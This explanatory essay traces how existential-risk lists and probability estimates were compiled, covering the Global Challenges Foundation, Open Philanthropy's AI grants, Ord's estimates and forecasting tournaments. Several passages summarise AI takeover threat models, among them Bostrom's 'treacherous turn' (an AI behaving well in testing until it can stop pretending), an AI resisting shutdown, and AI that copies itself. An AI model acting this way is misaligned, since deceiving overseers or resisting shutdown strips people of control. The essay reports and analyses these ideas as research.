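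The questionnaire also had no question on climate change, although the book has a chapter on it and the Oxford Martin School's official page on the event, *Conference* (2008), lists climate among the topics. Sandberg and Bostrom said that they had not meant to cover all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add their own. Several added climate disasters, a totalitarian world government or a shortage of resources. The published table has no probabilities for these additions, so it cannot show whether respondents thought climate change more or less dangerous than AI. Nanotechnology had two questions, just as it had two entries on Bostrom's 2002 list.

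Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on what is asked. In his chapter on insurance, Taylor described a 2005 survey in which the insurer Swiss Re asked executives of multinationals what most threatened their companies' finances. They put computer-related risk first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth. Computers presumably came first because the executives were thinking about their own businesses, not the survival of humanity.

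The Oxford participants filled in a single form, though better ways of collecting expert opinion existed. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts give anonymous estimates, see what the others said and then revise their own. Baum thought the book's most glaring gap in method was the lack of anything on formal techniques like this.

Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten human survival. One proposal was a global body like the UN's climate panel to study catastrophic risk. On AI and nanotechnology, some wanted governments to avoid funding the research, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first.

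### How people used the numbers

Bostrom cited the survey in a footnote to the 2013 paper that gave the range of 10 to 20 per cent. He described it as an informal poll of mainly academic experts and warned that they might not represent the wider expert community, but he did not mention the missing answers. He cited it alongside the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern used this assumption to calculate a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. He did not derive the figure from a study of hazards, so it is not independent support for a high estimate.

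Other users of the survey have missed some of its details. Beard and colleagues, who later collected such estimates, noted in an appendix that the 2008 predictions had no time frame, although Sandberg and Bostrom give the year 2100 in their opening paragraph. People have also compared the survey's 5 per cent for AI with Ord's later figure of about 10 per cent. But Ord's figure, like the one he gives for engineered pathogens, is not limited to extinction, and it runs to 2120, so the risk did not necessarily double.

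## How two foundations drew up their lists, 2013 to 2017

The 2008 Oxford volume could include a hazard simply because it made a useful chapter, but a foundation has to act on the hazards it lists, by campaigning or giving money away. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm made its list to persuade governments and companies to take extreme risks seriously. Open Philanthropy in San Francisco made one to decide what to fund. Both asked whether people could do anything about a hazard, which neither Leslie nor Bostrom had required.

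### The "infinite impact" threshold

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born Swedish investor, set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. The foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the chapter describing the hazards, and Dennis Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, wrote and edited most of the rest. Seth Baum, who had reviewed the 2008 volume, led the literature search.

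Pamlin based his idea of an "infinite impact" on Bostrom's existential risk but wanted a narrower category that policymakers could use. He defined an infinite impact as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. Few hazards would do that directly, so he added an "infinite impact threshold", the point at which a disaster could start a chain of events leading to collapse and then to an infinite impact. A hazard qualified if research showed that it could reach either level and people could change its probability or its effects.

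Experts consulted for the project suggested a provisional threshold of two billion people dying fairly quickly. Pamlin did not apply it consistently. When he explains why some hazards did not qualify, he uses a threshold of two billion people "negatively affected", which is far easier to meet.

Pamlin used the word "infinite" figuratively, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down when the loss includes every future generation. To show the scale, he assumed that humanity could last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, which makes three quadrillion future lives. At $28 million a life, a value he took from Posner, the loss is about $84 sextillion (he printed 86). Taken literally, an infinite loss would make it impossible to rank hazards, because it stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. A one in three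 million chance of ruin from a supervolcano would then be as bad as a one in ten chance from AI.

### From 34 hazards to twelve

Baum's review found 178 relevant books and reports. Forty publications surveyed at least three global dangers, and the reviewers could obtain 22 of them. They also read ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one. They recorded every danger mentioned in each publication, 34 kinds in all. Climate change appeared in 21 surveys, nuclear war in 18, pandemics in 17 and AI in 11. Some of the rarer entries, such as the refusal to have children (five surveys) and the shutdown of a simulation (one), had been on Leslie's or Bostrom's lists. The reviewers then checked the websites of 19 organisations that worked on several dangers, and found that 13 covered climate change and five covered AI.

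These counts of how often earlier compilers had mentioned a danger did not settle the final list. Accidents in physics experiments appeared in more surveys than AI did, but Pamlin thought them so improbable that he moved them into an entry for unknown dangers. He dropped gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them, and chemical pollution because its effects were too limited. He treated population growth as a cause of other risks.

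Participants in two workshops reviewed the list in January 2014, one at the Oxford institute and one at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. They removed nothing and added "global system collapse", although they agreed that there was still little research on whether it could have an infinite impact. The foundation thanked 23 people for their help, at the workshops or otherwise, and seven of them were staff of Bostrom's institute or visitors there.

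The foundation sorted the twelve risks into four groups. "Current" risks come from present economic and technological activity. "Exogenic" risks start outside human control. "Emerging" risks come mostly from technologies that could also reduce the other dangers. The last group has one entry, bad global governance. Pamlin gave most of the risks two probabilities for the next hundred years (two hundred years for climate change), one for crossing the threshold and one for an infinite impact. Dividing the second by the first gives the implied probability that a disaster that crosses the threshold would go on to have an infinite impact.

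| Risk | Group | Crosses the threshold | Infinite impact | Implied odds of ruin after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Current | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | Current | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | Current | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | Current | 0.5% | no estimate | – |
| Global system collapse | Current | no estimate | no estimate | – |
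| Major asteroid impact | Exogenic | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
| Supervolcano | Exogenic | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Synthetic biology | Emerging | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | Emerging | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | Emerging | 0–10% | 0–10% | 1 in 1 |
| Unknown consequences | Emerging | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Future bad global governance | Global policy | no estimate | no estimate | – |

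Pamlin called the figures rough and expected some to change by orders of magnitude. They range from calculations based on good data (asteroids) to guesses by interested experts (AI). He published them anyway because he thought people tend to treat a risk without a number as if its probability were zero.

### Why AI got a range of 0 to 10 per cent

AI is the only entry with a range, which is wide enough to put it anywhere from last place to first. The infinite-impact figures for all the other risks add up to about 0.14 per cent. If the true figure for AI is higher, AI is a bigger danger than all the other risks with estimates combined.

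Pamlin gave two reasons. The first was that less is known about AI than about any other risk on the list, since even people who expected powerful AI could not describe how it would work or how to build it from the technology of the time. The second was that the only existing estimates came from a small group that included many people with "a passion for AI". He used the same range in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. The 2008 Oxford survey had shown the same pattern, though the two results are hardly independent, since both came largely from people around one institute. Using the same range contradicts Pamlin's general statement that none of the twelve risks was likely to lead directly to an infinite impact.

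In his chapter, Armstrong argued that AI was more likely to cause extinction than a smaller disaster. An AI with human-level skills could copy itself and run faster on better hardware. If it became skilled at computer research, it could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described, and it would probably seek more resources whatever its goal. Unless its goals spelled out the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it would have reason to build a world without people. Armstrong thought it would attack only if it expected to win, and that an AI able to bring down civilisation could also hunt down the survivors. He added that general precautions, which help against most hazards, would be of little use against an intelligent opponent.

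The same abilities made AI a possible remedy. Armstrong thought a superintelligence with safe goals could "easily combat most other risks", and that whether people got one depended on how much effort they put into safety. Bostrom had made a similar case in 2002. Armstrong also described a milder future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The world would then contain many AIs of different abilities, and the main dangers would be mass unemployment and war fought with AI. He thought copies of human brains running on computers might be safer than other AIs because they would have human minds.

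Armstrong's list of notable events in 2013 included a mathematical model of competing AI teams that he had written with Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. In the model, each team can skimp on safety in order to finish first, and all of them end up taking more risk than they would like. The outcome is worse when the teams have more information, including how well their rivals are doing.

### AI in the foundation's later reports

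The Global Challenges Foundation went on to publish regular reports, and it changed its mind about what to list under AI. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* covers ten risks in three groups, with AI as the example of an emerging risk. Its compilers conceded that AI "might not seem like an immediate source of concern", but pointed out that nobody had known of nuclear weapons or climate change a hundred years earlier. The report appeared at about the time that OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which AI would have seemed a more immediate concern to most readers.

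The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) has only five entries: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. Jens Orback, a strategic adviser to the foundation, also names the military use of AI among the man-made risks in *About GCR 2026*. Uncontrolled superintelligence, the basis for AI's range of up to 10 per cent in 2015, has no entry of its own. The foundation's AI entry has therefore become narrower over a decade in which AI became far more capable. The foundation, which campaigns for better global governance, may have chosen military AI because governments can negotiate about it.

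### How Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and got most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its interest in catastrophes included many that fell short of extinction. Alexander Berger, one of its staff, defined a global catastrophic risk as one bad enough to worsen humanity's path over the very long term, even if only by dramatically slowing the rise in living standards. In an essay still on the organization's website, a staff member argues for working on disasters short of extinction even if humanity's long-run potential matters most.

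Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, compared the candidates by importance (how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be), crowdedness (the opposite of neglectedness) and tractability. He thought global catastrophic risks did well on importance and crowdedness but badly on tractability, because such disasters are so rare that a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had made a difference. In a separate overview, Open Philanthropy said it had no good sense of which measures against catastrophic risk in general would work best.

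Berger thought catastrophe prevention was neglected because its benefits go largely to future generations, who cannot vote or complain. People alive now share the rest so widely that no group has a strong reason to lobby for prevention. Foundations can wait longer for results than politicians can.

Berger chose neither asteroids nor large volcanic eruptions, though eruptions did better on importance and asteroids on tractability. An asteroid big enough that it might cause a global catastrophe hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, a chance of roughly 0.014 per cent per century. Because NASA had already found 93 per cent of these asteroids and none was on course to hit, Berger put the remaining risk at about 0.001 per cent. He thought the chance of an eruption large enough to cause major crop failures might be up to 1 per cent per century, a thousand times higher. But nobody can prevent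 an eruption, and scientists can barely predict one, whereas they can find asteroids.

The comparison also casts doubt on the Global Challenges Foundation's asteroid figure of 0.01 per cent. This is close to the chance before anyone started looking for asteroids, so Pamlin may not have accounted for the ones astronomers had tracked.

### Putting AI ahead of a likelier catastrophe

Effective altruists later turned the three criteria into a formula. The good done by an extra dollar is the harm at stake, times the share of the problem solved by each 1 per cent increase in funding, times the percentage increase that the dollar represents. Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on either nuclear war or AI. The probabilities below are invented, but the spending figures fall within Berger's rough ranges. He put philanthropic spending at tens of millions of dollars a year for nuclear security and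 single-digit millions at most for risks like AI. The example assumes that the two catastrophes would be equally bad and that each 1 per cent rise in funding removes 0.01 per cent of either risk.

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 5% | 1% |
| Existing spending | $30 million | $2 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 3.3% | 50% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.033% | 0.5% |
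| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Nuclear war is five times as likely as an AI catastrophe, but money does three times as much good when spent on AI. This result is fragile because money would do equal good in either area if work on AI were only a third as effective as work on nuclear weapons. In 2014 nobody could measure their relative effectiveness.

How crowded a field looks also depends on whose money a donor counts. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, so by total spending the field was one of the most crowded. Berger counted mainly philanthropic money, and by that measure the field was almost empty. He argued that foundations have different incentives from governments, and that a small grant might influence how a government spends a much larger sum.

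On this basis, in June 2014, Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on and governance of geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second, and AI third. He set nuclear weapons aside because that field was more crowded, although he thought their potential for extreme harm was as great as that of his top three. He treated the lack of spending on AI as an opportunity, whereas under Posner's method, described in the 2008 volume, it would have implied that society considered the risk tiny.

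### What the donor thought of AI before and after 2014

Open Philanthropy's founders were sceptics at first. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and advised against giving it money. He argued, among other things, that it had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which would answer questions and suggest plans without acting on its own. Open Philanthropy was also optimistic about technology in general. *Possible global catastrophic risks*, an early catalogue of its candidates for funding, described further economic development as likely to be very good for people overall.

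By June 2014 Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about how promising work on AI was. Berger noted that most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous machines as a substantial risk, and his instinct was to defer to them. He kept AI on the list partly because he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers supporting their lack of concern. He expected any AI programme to be smaller than those for biosecurity and geoengineering. In a note added to the post, Karnofsky wrote that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work even if it had a low chance of making a difference, and he saw no well-funded, full-time effort involving mainstream computer scientists.

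Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few weeks later, in July 2014. He argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals are largely independent, so a very clever AI need not want anything humans would consider worthwhile. He also expanded on the idea behind Yudkowsky's "convergent subgoals", and argued that almost any AI would have reason to avoid being switched off. The most worrying possibility he described was a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Good behaviour in testing may therefore not be evidence of good goals. Much of the book discusses possible safeguards and how each could fail.

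The book came too late to influence the Global Challenges Foundation's list, which the workshops had reviewed six months before, and Armstrong was in any case a colleague of Bostrom's. It had more effect on Open Philanthropy. A staff update that autumn describes AI as one of several lower-priority investigations, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. The staff wanted to hear what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like Bostrom's, but they paused the work because they learned that somebody else was about to bring those scientists together.

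### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It invited AI researchers from academia and industry as well as people who worried about superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy sent two representatives. Afterwards many participants signed an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then gave $10 million for such research.

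Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update". Its staff concluded from the letter that many people with relevant expertise thought AI might carry real risks and that useful research could start now. That conclusion answered the question on which Berger and Karnofsky had differed. But the letter does not mention extinction, and a researcher worried only about accidents and crime could honestly have signed it. The letter was good evidence that preparatory research was respectable and possible, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe was.

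The conference also made AI less neglected. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they no longer knew how to judge how crowded the field was, and that they would watch what the Future of Life Institute funded and what gaps remained. They made hiring a biosecurity specialist their top priority and put AI in a second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that would help against several risks. They saw biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence".

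By March 2016, Open Philanthropy's main page on catastrophic risks listed two focus areas, pandemics and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That spring Karnofsky explained why AI had become a higher priority. He put the chance that AI would transform society within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and he thought the field was still very small. Later that year he wrote an essay on how he had changed his mind since his critique of the Singularity Institute.

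### The first AI grants

Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant in August 2015, giving about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute. The institute had received more good research proposals than Musk's money could fund, and Open Philanthropy's staff had been looking for funding gaps of this kind. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and was one of the few prominent researchers who already argued that the problem was urgent.

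The same year, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. It said publicly that it had doubts, because the reviewers it had consulted were mostly unimpressed by the institute's technical papers. In 2017 it gave the institute another $3.75 million, citing a very positive review of one new paper.

The most disputed grant went to OpenAI in March 2017. Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Neglectedness cannot have been the main reason, since OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015. Open Philanthropy said the partnership would let it influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. In effect, it was paying for access to an organization that might build the dangerous technology. Critics have objected that the money also helped OpenAI build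 that technology.

The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic.

### Does neglectedness reward speculation?

Some hazards get no money because they are not real. Nobody funds defences against an alien invasion, for example, so neglectedness alone is a poor guide for donors. Defenders reply that the criteria are multiplied together, so a problem with almost no importance scores badly however neglected it is. Karnofsky also asked whether people were doing nothing about AI out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or because nobody had properly considered the question.

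Open Philanthropy's record gives this reply some support. Its staff also completed a brief investigation of advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom had ranked this hazard first in 2002, and the Global Challenges Foundation gave it a 0.8 per cent chance of crossing the foundation's threshold. Few donors were interested in it and the danger was highly speculative, yet it did not become a focus area. In 2015 Open Philanthropy placed geomagnetic storms, for which the scientific evidence was far better, in its second tier.

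The objection is still reasonable when the probability is a guess. Berger could estimate spending on AI to within a factor of a few, but the foundation in Stockholm could only put the probability of disaster between zero and 10 per cent, so multiplying the two gave a very uncertain answer. The judgement that AI was worth funding therefore came mainly from conversations and arguments, and the formula added little. AI has since advanced much faster than most researchers expected in 2014, which makes the decision to fund it look better, though fast progress alone does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

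### Do donors shape the evidence they use?

Berger wrote that it could be valuable to pay for a public assessment of AI risk by credible researchers, because none existed. A donor who does so will later rely on evidence it paid for. This can introduce a bias even if everyone is honest, because researchers who think a danger is serious are more likely to apply for money to study it, and those who conclude that it is small have little reason to apply again. After a few years, most of the recognised experts may be people the donor chose.

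The two foundations drew on a small, overlapping circle of people from the beginning. Berger pointed readers to public notes of two conversations with people who thought about catastrophic risks as a whole, one with Baum, who led the literature review for the Global Challenges Foundation, and one with Shulman, Armstrong's co-author. Nick Beckstead, whom the Global Challenges Foundation thanked for his help, moved from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy's staff at the end of 2014. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $2 million. The two lists' agreement about AI therefore counts for much less than two independent opinions would.

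Cremer and Kemp made a related complaint in 2021, that research on existential risk depended too heavily on a few wealthy donors. They said some colleagues had worried that publishing the criticism would cost them funding.

Donors have answers to this criticism. Berger said that an assessment would be useful even if it showed that most researchers were right to be unconcerned. Hardly anyone else was funding the work in 2015, so without the donors there would have been less evidence rather than better evidence. Open Philanthropy also published its reviewers' criticisms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its own conflicts of interest over OpenAI, which most foundations would have kept private. Such disclosure helps readers discount a biased judgement, but it does not give them an independent one. In 2017 few people knew enough about AI risk to provide one and did not already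 work for, advise or receive money from the same small group of organisations.

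## Toby Ord's probabilities and the forecasting tournament

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation could only place the chance of ruin from AI between zero and 10 per cent. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a single figure of 1 in 10. Ord worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute and had helped to found effective altruism. His book covers much the same hazards as the earlier lists, but it gives each one a probability of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

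### Ord's table

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, for each source | Sources of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Unaligned AI |
| 1 in 30 | Engineered pandemics; dangers from human activity that nobody has foreseen |
| 1 in 50 | Other dangers from human activity |
| 1 in 1,000 | Climate change; nuclear war; environmental damage of other kinds |
| 1 in 10,000 | Supervolcanoes; natural pandemics; all natural hazards combined, leaving out pandemics |
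| 1 in 1,000,000 | Asteroids and comets |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Exploding stars |
| 1 in 6 | Everything together |

AI makes up more than half of Ord's total of 1 in 6. Readers often miss that his figures include catastrophes that leave survivors. For example, 80,000 Hours' introduction to its interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, describes the 1 in 6 as the chance of humanity "being extinguished".

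Ord's figures for natural risks rest on humanity's long survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 3,000, which is less than one in a trillion. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance would be 5 per cent, and with Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000, it would be 74 per cent. Our survival therefore all but rules out a risk of 1 in 100 and counts against 1 in 1,000, but it fits Ord's figure well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached an upper limit close to 1 in 1,000 per century.

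Ord had no such record for AI. He started from surveys in which AI researchers gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century, and then judged how likely such machines were to take control of the future. His overall estimate of 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of takeover if such machines are built, a figure that isn't based on any observation.

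Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher working for Open Philanthropy, broke his own estimate for 2070 into more steps. The researcher Rose Hadshar lists the first four:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65 per cent).
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy it (80 per cent).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive anyway (40 per cent).
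- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause something like a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).

These probabilities multiply to about 14 per cent, and Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe was 5 per cent. Each probability is still a judgement, but a reader who thinks the third should be 20 per cent can see that the result halves. Readers can't adjust a single estimate of 1 in 10 in this way.

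*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a generally admiring commentary, quotes Ord's warning that the purpose of his numbers is to "show the right order of magnitude", and adds that people may anchor on them too strongly. Ord also assumed that humanity will recognise the dangers and act, and thought the total would be about twice as high if it didn't. A low figure therefore does not show that nobody needs to act, because it partly reflects how much he expected people to do about that risk.

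By early 2024 Ord thought some of the risks had changed, but he gave no new figures because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had pulled out. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He softened this to "mixed" after a reader pointed out that scientists now expected serious harm at lower temperatures.

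He saw both good and bad news on pandemics and AI as well. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year. He had written the book with game-playing AI agents in mind, whereas language models were not agents by nature and had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values. He expected that people would turn them into agents, as they since have. He also worried that the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, though governments had started to take the danger seriously.

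Critics have concentrated on the largest risks in Ord's table. James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that engineered pandemics and AI are far less dangerous than Ord contends. Ord's claim that we live at a uniquely perilous time depends on those two estimates, so it fails if they are far too high, even if existential risk is still higher than it should be. Fodor's own estimate for AI is 0.0005 per cent by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

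### The tournament of 2022

Two people who have read the same arguments can give probabilities that differ by a factor of 20,000, so it would be useful to know whose judgement to trust. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had spent decades scoring predictions and identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on questions about politics and economics that are settled within a year or so. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

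The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to set up, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The call for recruits, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

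Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. They had to write down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations, so they had a motive to persuade as well as to predict.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicts what the other specialists and superforecasters will say, and those who come closest score best. The idea is that people will have to think about the evidence to guess the considered opinion of a careful group, though strictly the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions.

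The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's figures for comparison. The forecasts come from the superforecasters, except in the second row. "Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Cause | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| AI, according to AI specialists | 12% | 3% | – |
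| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by AI about eight times likelier than the superforecasters did. Hadshar overstates the agreement between Ord and the superforecasters by writing that they differ on the size of the risks but agree on the ratios between them. Both rank AI as the likeliest cause of extinction or its equivalent, but Ord considers it a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters about five times. The superforecasters also reverse his order for the next two risks, judging nuclear war seven times likelier than an engineered pathogen to end humanity. The figures for pathogens come from a survey held after the tournament, because the funders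 worried that months of discussing pathogens might spread dangerous ideas.

### Why nobody changed sides

The arguments for the low figure were mostly practical. Killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. People would fight back, AI might strengthen defences as well as attacks, and an AI seeking resources might look for them in space. Those who gave higher figures replied that there were many possible methods, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. It might act against people to avoid being switched off, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Remote survivors are a good argument against extinction, but they do little to reduce the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

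Months of this barely changed participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes's theorem requires, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed and knew they would never be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

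Some participants gave a more mundane explanation. They said that specialists and superforecasters had already been working for months by the time they met, that nobody had to post in the discussions, and that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to forecasting skill. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers had recruited partly through blogs and Twitter, and people who already feared AI were probably more willing to spend several months on the subject. The small circle that had shaped the two foundations' lists was again well represented among the experts.

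Superforecasters did better on reciprocal scoring, and in both groups the high scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put extinction by AI at 0.24 per cent, below the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting those of the specialists. Superforecasters are a small community whose members had long discussed forecasting together, so the scores are weak evidence that the lower numbers are right.

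Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when they imagined dividing $50 billion with nobody yet spending anything. Donors had reasoned since 2014 that extra money does more good in neglected areas, and here people who put the chance of extinction by AI well under 1 per cent accepted the same reasoning.

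### The follow-up study

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. This time the question covered permanent collapse as well as extinction. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Of the worried participants who lowered their figure and explained why, half credited the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

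Lack of effort or understanding does not explain the gap well. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The two sides also agreed that AI had about a 90 per cent chance of beating humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. Much of their dispute about this century is therefore about how quickly AI will change the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group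 started from the arrival of humans on new continents, where most large mammals then died out, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether a testing organisation such as METR would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would narrow the gap, on average, by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 points to 21.5. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that debate will settle the matter.

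Several sceptics disliked the label. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high".

### What AI researchers say

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments do, but their respondents spend only minutes on the question. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching human level. They put the chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three, but those outcomes include much besides extinction.

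Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered a version of the question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high probabilities.

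The wording of the question also affected the answers. Another set of respondents was asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. A third version, limited to the next hundred years, produced a mean of 14.4 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites this mean alongside estimates from well-known individuals, which range from below 0.01 per cent (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at 10 to 20 per cent.

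Differences in what people have read may explain part of the spread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the current name for Yudkowsky's point that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to seek resources. The least worried tended to know least about these ideas. Reading more might make them worry more, but it is equally plausible that people who find the danger silly don't read about it.

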